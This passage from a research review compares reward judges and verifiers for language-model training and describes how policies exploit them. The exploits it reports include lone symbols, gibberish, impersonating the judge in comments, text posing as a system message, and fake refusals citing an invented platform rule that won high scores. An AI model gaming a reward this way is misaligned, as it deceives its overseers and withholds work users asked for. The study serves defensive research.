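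The reward jumped around step 450 of training with the fine-tuned verifier, but scores from GPT-4o, a stronger model used as the gold label, did not rise with it and later fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a lone symbol such as "{" or with long gibberish. With the original model as verifier, the reward and the gold label stayed close. That run's best checkpoint averaged 57.3% on six mathematics tests, compared with 55.6% for the fine-tuned verifier and 55.0% for the rules alone.

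Huang and colleagues also tested verifiers on a probe set. The table compares four verifiers on both kinds of static test and in training.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall | Accepts empty symbols | Accepts gibberish | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 23.6% | 20.8% | no |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 0.73 | 0.62 | 29.5% | 10.6% | yes |
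| General-Verifier | 0.90 | 0.86 | 5.9% | 18.1% | no |
| xVerify-3B-Ia | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.2% | 0.0% | no |

Static tests were misleading about both verifiers. The policy exploited the fine-tuned verifier, even though it had better precision and recall than the original. The policy did not exploit the original, which had looked unsafe in the probes. Gibberish became one of the two main exploits, although fine-tuning had halved the verifier's acceptance of it.

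The tests were still of some use. Neither of the two verifiers with the highest precision and recall was exploited during training, and the one that passed the probes, xVerify-3B-Ia, gave rewards that stayed within 0.004 of the gold label. This verifier outputs a verdict without writing out its reasoning. Huang and colleagues think this makes it harder to mislead, because there is no written reasoning for an answer to steer.

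The fine-tuned verifier also failed on two other datasets. On one covering general science, the policy ended training at 35.9% on a test of graduate-level questions, compared with 36.4% before any training and 41.4% after training with the rules alone. The comparison between the fine-tuned verifier and the original model does not isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because only the fine-tuned verifier's prompt included the question.

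Starting accuracy predicted exploitation much better in Wang's study, apparently because of the kind of error involved. Wang's policies exploited plausible mistakes that are common in any sample of their answers, so a judge that handled them badly had a low AUC. Accepting a lone "{", by contrast, barely lowers a static score. Wang therefore limits the AUC result to general-purpose models not fine-tuned as judges.

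Huang and colleagues suggest that their policy failed to exploit the original model because the policy was too weak. Lyu and colleagues later found that a policy starting from a different state could sometimes exploit the model.

### Reasoning judges and a gold label that failed

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies policies that answer general user requests, where no program can check the answers. The gold label was a score from 0 to 9 given by gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model. Liu's team used these scores to fine-tune Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges gave a score at once, while others reasoned first. The team then trained three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, against the judges for up to 1,200 steps.

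Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up with a high score from its judge and a low one from gpt-oss-120b, the gold judge. Larger judges delayed the collapse in the gold score and allowed a higher peak, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the collapse. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score rose along with the judge's.

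Static agreement with gpt-oss-120b did not predict this difference. The table gives agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, given scoring guides by the gold judge | 89.7 | low |
| 8B, reasoning, never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | high |
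| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | high |

The third and fourth judges agree with the gold judge almost equally often, but only one of them failed. Of the five judges, the one that agrees with the gold judge most often also failed.

Liu and colleagues then read the successful policies' outputs. When prompted for 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful, the Llama-3.1-8B policy produced a refusal stating that platform policy forbade writing text. It added a fake end-of-response marker, praise for the refusal, and a made-up rule banning exactly this request. All of the more than 100 answers the researchers inspected used this strategy. The gold judge gave such answers high scores, even after the researchers tried several warnings in its instructions.

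So the policies had exploited the gold judge too. The reasoning judges had learned to imitate that judge's reasoning, and they may have picked up its blind spots along with its skill. They were far better by the gold score, but the policy's answers were worthless to a user who wanted an essay. The experiment doesn't show which kind of judge would be better by a label that the policy couldn't exploit.

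The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model, the Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. Another Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3 on both. The two Qwen policies trained against the same single-answer judges did not reach that level.

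A gold label that comes from another language model can therefore fail in the same way as the judge it is supposed to check. This weakens any result that depends on such a label, including the rises and falls that Gao and colleagues measured. Reference answers in mathematics are much safer, which is one reason so many of these experiments use them.

### Judges weaker than the policy

Future developers may have to train models more capable than any available judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, simulated that situation with a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy and a weaker frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The problems resembled those in a demanding American school competition. The judge voted eight times without seeing a reference answer, and the reward was the share of votes for the policy's solution. On its own, the judge solved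 about 67% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that and soon surpassed it.

In ordinary training, held-out accuracy rose to a peak of 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern, whereas accuracy stayed flat in Wang's experiments. The policy learned to impersonate the judge in comments within its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

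Kenton and colleagues compared this with debate. The same policy also played a critic, which read each solution and argued against it before the judge voted. If the solution earned a reward of $r$, the critic earned $1 - r$. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without debate, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% when an answer checker gave the reward, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate also kept accuracy near its peak for many more training steps, which matters more in practice because a developer without gold labels can't tell when to stop training.

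Part of that delay may come from slower training. The debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the policy to write solutions. Slower training alone would not obviously explain the higher peak.

The critic could also exploit the judge. With no length limit, it won on almost every problem by writing long critiques, so the researchers required between 50 and 150 words. They think players in debate training will exploit the judge by default unless developers constrain them.

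Another experiment used a weaker judge, with its reasoning turned off and its response limited to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited this judge faster, as one would expect from a static comparison. But when the policy could reply to the critic before the vote, accuracy with the weakened judge nearly matched accuracy with the standard judge and a critic but no reply. The policy also exploited the standard judge sooner when the judge compared two solutions side by side instead of grading one. A developer who ranks judges under one procedure and trains under another could therefore pick the wrong judge.

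### A training run as a test

A training run measures what the developer cares about, and it can expose flaws that nobody thought to list. A probe set would probably not have included an invented platform policy tailored to each request. If the gold label is sound, a run in which the trained model exploits the judge also proves that the judge can be exploited with that model and training recipe.

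A run that fails to exploit the judge is much weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because one policy trained with one recipe is only one attacker. Training length alone can decide the result. If Huang and colleagues had stopped at step 400, their fine-tuned verifier would have seemed robust. Liu and colleagues' policies improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their gold scores rose sharply, whereas Wang's runs lasted at most 250 steps.

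The evidence on how policy size affects exploitation is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, Wang's two policies took nearly the same number of steps to reach a fooled fraction of 0.3, but the larger one took about half as many as the smaller to reach 0.5. Each comparison covers only two sizes, which is too few to rule out a sudden change at some larger size.

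The ranking also depends on when the developer measures the policy. When the smaller policy was measured at its best checkpoint under each judge, Wang's seven judges were practically indistinguishable, since none had produced a detectable gain. At step 150, the policy's accuracy ranged from 2% to 33%, depending on the judge. The choice of judge matters most to developers who can't measure true quality and so can't pick the best checkpoint.

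Computing time limits how many attackers a developer can try. Wang's whole study took about 67 hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor, or the equivalent. One of Liu and colleagues' full runs with a reasoning judge used 64 such processors for about 120 hours, or 7,680 processor-hours. Ranking judges with a small policy and then training the large one against the winner would take much less computing time. Wang's four shared judges kept their order when the policy tripled in size, but both policies came from the same family and had learned from the same worked solutions.

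## Audits made before training: predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Probe sets show which worthless answers a judge accepts, but not how often a policy produces them. Lyu and colleagues measured both before training and tested whether the two measurements together predict which flaw a policy will exploit.

### Exposure

Take one pattern of worthless answer, such as a lone symbol. Its propensity $p$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that fit the pattern, and $F$ is the judge's false-positive rate for it. In a training step with $N$ answers, the expected number of rewarded answers of this kind is

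$$E = N\,p\,F.$$

A pattern's exposure is the number of answers per training step that contain the pattern and are rewarded by the judge. Lyu and colleagues use 256 answers per step. Suppose one pattern appears in 4% of the policy's answers and the judge accepts it 61% of the time. Its exposure is about 6.2 answers per step. A second pattern that appears in 1.1% of answers and is accepted 90% of the time has an exposure of only about 2.5. The policy should exploit the first pattern first, although the second would rank as the worse flaw on a probe set.

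To test this, Lyu and colleagues needed policies that produced the patterns often enough. Only 19 of the 174,760 answers from the ordinary policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, fitted any of the 14 families of worthless answers, which gave an exposure below 0.03 even for a judge that accepted all of them. They therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some of these with worthless ones. They trained three versions of the policy, and each family made up 0.3% of the examples for one version, 1.2% for another and 4.0% for the third. A pattern's propensity therefore varied independently of how readily the judges accepted it.

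They then ran GRPO 36 times. In 24 runs, they trained each of the three policies against each of four core judges, once on hard problems and once on easy ones. In nine more, they trained the same policies on hard problems only, against three judges held back to test whether the predictions transfer. The last three runs were controls with nothing planted. They counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers was at least 5 percentage points above its starting value in two consecutive evaluations.

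### What exposure predicted

The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 runs. The table compares four measures available before training. AUROC is the chance that a measure scores a randomly chosen exploited pattern above a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Measure | Runs in which it named the first exploited pattern | AUROC in the 24 core runs |
|---|---|---|
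| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's static accuracy | cannot name a pattern | 0.379 |

In five of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest propensity. The false-positive rate alone predicted whether a pattern would be exploited at all nearly as well as exposure did. Exposure's lead of 0.037 is small, though its 95% interval (0.020 to 0.055) excludes zero.

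Static accuracy gives every pattern in a run the same score, so it was unlikely to do well here. But a figure below 0.5 means that it did worse than chance. The results on hard problems explain why.

| Core judge | Static accuracy | Runs on hard problems with exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 0.985 | 0 of 3 |
| R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B | 0.979 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.967 | 3 of 3 |
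| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.933 | 1 of 3 |

The most accurate judge was also the safest, but the least accurate came second.

Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. The fit puts the start at about 280 steps divided by the exposure, so exploitation of the two patterns in the example above would begin after about 43 and 109 steps. Before training each later run, Lyu and colleagues used this fit to record a window for when exploitation would begin, and for every correctly predicted pattern it began inside that window. The windows were wide, though. For a prediction of 82 steps, the window ran from 44 to 153.

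No policy learned to exploit a pattern with an exposure below 1.92 in the main runs. That threshold comes from the core runs, so only the three held-out judges provide a fair test of it. The threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine runs with those judges.

### The same judge, safe with one policy and unsafe with another

The second and fourth judges in the table are the fine-tuned verifier and the original model that Huang and colleagues had compared in training. Both faced the same three starting policies, so only their false-positive rates differed. The fine-tuned verifier accepted "Thought process:" on 61% of problems and the original on 37%, and the gap was wider for a lone "{". The original judge's highest exposure exceeded 1.92 with only one of the three policies, which was also the only one that exploited it. A developer who had tried either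 of the other two policies would have found no problem.

All three policies with planted patterns exploited Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on hard problems. The control policy, which had no planted patterns, did not exploit this judge in any of three 300-step runs. A developer who tested only the control policy would have ranked this judge equal to xVerify-0.5B-I, which resisted every policy. Gradient masking can similarly make an image classifier look robust to attacks that rely on its gradients.

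The flaw can matter even if the ordinary policy changes little. A pattern in 4% of a small fine-tuning set was enough, and training data copied from another model could contain answers with that pattern by accident.

### Two patterns at a time

Worthless answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than would occur by accident. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained six more policies with only two planted patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose each pair so that exposure disagreed with one of the simpler measures. The table shows one run of each kind.

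| Judge | Planted pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | First exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | claim of authority | 2.1% | 0.61 | 3.3 | yes, at step 60 |
| | claim that a proof exists | 0.6% | 0.90 | 1.4 | no |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | lone "{" | 2.5% | 0.69 | 4.3 | yes, at step 40 |
| | "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 0.86 | 1.5 | no |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | claim that a proof exists | 1.4% | 0.90 | 3.2 | yes, at step 60 |
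| | text posing as a system message | 1.9% | 0.30 | 1.4 | no |

Exposure correctly predicted which pattern the policy would exploit first in all six runs. The false-positive rate alone gave the wrong prediction in four runs, and propensity alone gave the wrong prediction in the other two.

### Blocking a flaw, and later takeovers

A developer who finds a flaw can block it with a rule. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four runs with one pattern always rejected. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs, while the false-positive rate did not predict it in any. In two of the runs, the blocked pattern was the one the policy had originally exploited first. The policy exploited another pattern instead, starting only 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 in the other.

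Exposure predicts only the first exploit, because it describes the starting policy. In six runs a second pattern took off later, and each time the judge accepted it more readily than the first. In the run with "{" and "Thought process:" shown above, the second pattern took off 10 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300.

The way GRPO computes advantages explains the change. A pattern becomes more common when the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in its group. At the start, the judges accepted about 21% of all answers, so a pattern with a false-positive rate of 0.69 spread easily. Once that pattern fills most groups, the average acceptance rate is close to 0.69. Another pattern can then spread only if the judge accepts it more often than that and the policy still produces it. In one run, the policy had stopped producing the pattern with the higher false-positive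 rate by then, so the first exploit was not replaced.

Exposure shows which flaw will appear first, and the false-positive rate suggests which flaw might dominate a longer run.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

In the runs with planted patterns, the policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems, which the ordinary policy had solved once or twice in eight tries. It exploited none in the 12 runs on easy problems, which the ordinary policy had solved five to seven times in eight, even though some patterns on the easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4.

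If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight answers in a group, GRPO's formula gives each accepted answer an advantage of

$$A = \frac{1-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones. The formula gives accepted answers an advantage of about 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. Each accepted exploit therefore pushed the policy more than twice as hard on the hard problems, where it was often the only accepted answer in its group.

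Rejected answers matter too, because each one pushes the policy away from the pattern. On average a pattern gains only if its false-positive rate exceeds $q$. A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time is well above average on hard problems, but slightly below average on easy ones, where honest answers do better. Lyu and colleagues tried a score that includes this effect,

$$p\,\frac{F - q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},$$

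and its AUROC was 0.993, compared with 0.974 for plain exposure.

The mix of sources also differed between the hard and easy problems, and Lyu and colleagues did not train on sets drawn from a single source. Difficulty is the most likely explanation, but they haven't separated its effect from that of the source.

### How far the result reaches

All of this evidence comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, trained for 300 steps on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned policies, so they are not independent tests. The audit covers only patterns that someone has listed, and a larger policy might find others. Fine-tuning on planted strings is also a crude substitute for the ways a policy might pick up such habits naturally. Other attempts at prediction have been less successful, and Wang's blind test on three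 new judges was inconclusive.

Exposure is also less informative when the training recipe changes. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied programming tasks with deliberate loopholes in the tests, using 325 training runs. It defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the policy's answers exploit the loophole. A policy that exploited the loophole more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach onset. Even with the same starting policy, onset depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of answers per problem. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) similarly argues that reward hacking depends on both how training unfolds and how well the reward is specified.

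These findings are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns within a run while keeping the recipe almost constant. But they mean that a threshold like 1.92 probably won't carry over to another recipe. One of Deng and colleagues' observations even fits the result on hard problems. Ordering problems from easy to hard brought on hacking earlier than many other orders did, perhaps because honest solutions become rare late in training and compete less with the exploit.

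Repeated runs of the same recipe also varied a good deal. Deng and colleagues trained eight recipes ten times each and used five of the runs to predict the median onset in the other five. The rank correlation across recipes was only 0.67. Their simulator uses ten runs with a smaller model to learn how reinforcement spreads from one problem to another, and it reached 0.85 without any training on the target recipes. If repeated runs with the same judge vary this much, a ranking based on one or two runs per judge is mostly noise.

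### Searching for flaws that nobody has listed

Finding unknown flaws requires a search, and Bukharin and colleagues' trained attacker is the most direct example for reward models. Besides a judge they had trained, they attacked three leading ones and found a different weakness in each. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, for example, gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question. Attacks on one judge transferred weakly or not at all to the others. Testing other judges against a fixed collection of one judge's flaws would therefore overstate their robustness, so each judge needs its own search.

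The results also depended on what kind of grader judged the attacks. The table gives the share of attacks that each of three kinds counted as successful.

| Judge under attack | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The 70-billion-parameter judge appears by far the most robust of the three when Llama 405B grades the attacks, but about as easy to fool as the largest judge when people grade them. Bukharin and colleagues point out that the attacks may fool the language models used as graders too. The searches also differed, because the attacker used the 70-billion-parameter judge as its second opinion when attacking the other two and needed a different one when attacking that judge itself.

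Failing to find a successful attack is weak evidence that a judge is robust, as it is for image classifiers. Under a strict definition of success, the full attack worked on 93% of prompts, while versions with parts of its design removed worked on 73%, 16% and 0%. A tester who had built only the weakest version would have concluded that the judge was robust.

The robustness that this search measures barely affects scores on static benchmarks. Bukharin and colleagues' hardened judge scored 84.0% on RewardBench, compared with 83.3% for the ordinary one. Two rounds of hardening and the subsequent policy training took 672 A100 GPU-hours, three times as many as the usual procedure.

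Bukharin and colleagues' attacker searches for answers on which two judges disagree, so it misses any flaw the judges share. Beigi and colleagues attribute the method's weaker results on sycophancy and on cheating in programming tasks to this, since judges trained on the same data tend to learn the same biases. When they retrained a judge on answers from their own attacker, which doesn't use a second judge, a Llama policy's sycophancy rate was 43.1%, compared with 47.6% under Bukharin and colleagues' method.

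For tasks that a program can check, researchers now use AI agents as attackers. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) audited 1,860 tasks by having three leading models try to pass each task's checker without doing the work. They succeeded on 409 tasks (22%) without seeing the checker's code. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) alternates such an attacker with a second agent that repairs the checker. This reduced the success rate of known exploits from 62% to 0% on one benchmark, but only from 50% to 39% on another. Letting the attacker read the checker's code also revealed exploits that it had missed without the code.

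At least one developer audits training environments before training its own models. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes an agent that searched programming environments for ways to earn reward dishonestly. The developers fixed the weaknesses it found and repeated the search, which turned up more, until the agent found none. They still inspected the policy's work throughout training, because a policy that keeps changing may discover shortcuts the agent missed.

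### Fuzzing the checker

Fuzzing is a software testing method that feeds a program many automatically generated, often malformed inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies it to programs that compute rewards. Ray ran each generated answer through two versions of a checker, one with deliberate but realistic bugs and one stricter. An answer that only the buggy version accepts points to a specific repair. The buggy checkers accepted 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong tool calls (structured requests to other software) and 56% of wrong programs, while the strict ones accepted none.

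The bugs were Ray's own, so these rates don't describe the checkers developers use. A test of existing software on 100 mathematics answers is more useful. Sixty of the answers were wrong under a rule that the final answer must be clearly marked. One widely available checker, math-verify, accepted 10 of the 60. All 10 mentioned the right value somewhere without marking it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the rule. A second checker accepted none of the 60, and both accepted all 40 right answers. But the second checker could read fewer answers than math-verify (76, compared with 90), so it might reject some right answers written in other formats.

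A third program, which checks tool calls, accepted none of 80 wrong calls because it failed to read any of them. A low false-positive rate is meaningless unless we also know the share of right answers the checker accepts and the share of all answers it can read. The same is true of reward judges, since a judge that rejects everything has zero exposure to every flaw.

Ray used a simple search over a fixed pool of answer templates and did not train any language models. The search found an exploit in the buggy mathematics and tool-call checkers within four tries every time. But the pool contained plenty of exploits, and a real policy might produce them rarely or never, because fuzzing measures a checker's false-positive rate and not how likely a policy is to produce the answers that the checker wrongly accepts.

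### Flaws that earn reward but do little harm

A flaw can also have high exposure and still barely affect the policy. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained policies on 250 short Python tasks with two sets of tests. The original set has about three tests per task and lets many wrong programs pass, while a stricter set has about 105. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing the hypotheses and methods of analysis before the data existed.

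Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the model and recorded the share of those passing the original tests that failed the stricter ones. This audit takes little compute and, much like exposure, measures the policy and the tests together. It predicted well where errors would earn reward. Across tasks, the share it recorded had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of rewarded programs that failed the stricter tests during training. On tasks the audit had flagged, 46% of rewarded programs failed the stricter tests, compared with 2% on the rest.

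Yet after 400 steps, the policies trained with the stricter tests were only 0.20 percentage points better on new tasks, and Zhang could rule out an advantage of more than 0.75 points at the 95% level. The share of false positives among rewarded programs stayed about the same, averaging 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Runs of 800 steps with two other models also showed no growth, although one comparison was too small to exclude a modest rise.

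Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives from the main model and confirmed that about 48% were truly wrong programs. The others failed the stricter tests for reasons such as defective tests or time limits. The number of truly wrong programs did not grow, and Zhang found the same kinds of wrong output in the untrained models. Zhang concluded that the tests were rewarding mistakes the models already made, and that the policy had not learned to exploit the tests.

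The results probably differ from those of Lyu and colleagues because some flaws apply to more problems than others. A lone "{" can pass on most problems, so each reward for it strengthens the same behavior everywhere. A wrong program that passes three tests usually does so on only one task. Correct programs often pass on that task too and earn the same advantage, so training doesn't favor the wrong one. Narrow flaws can still be harmful, since Wang's policies drifted toward ordinary mistakes that language-model judges found plausible. But a developer who ranked Zhang's two sets of tests by false-positive rate would have expected the resulting policies to differ much more than they did.

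### A procedure for comparing judges

Nobody seems to have tested the following steps together, but each addresses a failure in the experiments above.

1. Sample the policy that the developer intends to train, on the questions planned for training, and include hard ones. Lyu and colleagues' 4,000 samples were about 5% of the answers in one training run. If a pattern never appears in 4,000 samples, its propensity is very likely below 0.075%, which limits its exposure to about 0.19 in a step of 256 answers.

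2. Measure each judge's exposure on those samples. Cover ordinary mistakes as well as known worthless patterns, and record how many right answers the judge accepts and how many answers it fails to read. A pattern is more dangerous if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's average answer.

3. Search for new flaws. Give every judge its own attacker, with the same method and the same computing budget. Try each flaw on all the other judges, then measure how often the intended policy produces it, because a flaw that only the attacker can reach may never matter in training.

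4. Train several policies against each judge for a short time, with several random seeds. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* shows why one model family is not enough. Its researchers had trouble getting Qwen 3 models to hack programming tasks through reinforcement learning, whereas fine-tuning experiments showed that GPT-OSS models generalize the habit much more readily. One of the policies can have planted flaws, as a stress test with its own separate results. The number of runs matters as well. If a policy exploits a judge in a third of all runs, three runs will all look clean 30% of the time, and eight runs about 4% of the time.

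5. Check the policy's answers against gold labels throughout each run, using labels that the policy can't influence, and have people read some of the answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that comparing only the start and end of a run can confuse the moment when a shortcut becomes obvious with the moment when it first emerges.

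6. Report the worst result for each judge together with the effort spent on finding it: samples, attacker queries, training steps, policies and seeds. The worst of ten runs will usually look worse than the worst of three, so every judge needs the same number. If two judges differ by less than repeated runs of the same judge do, report a tie.
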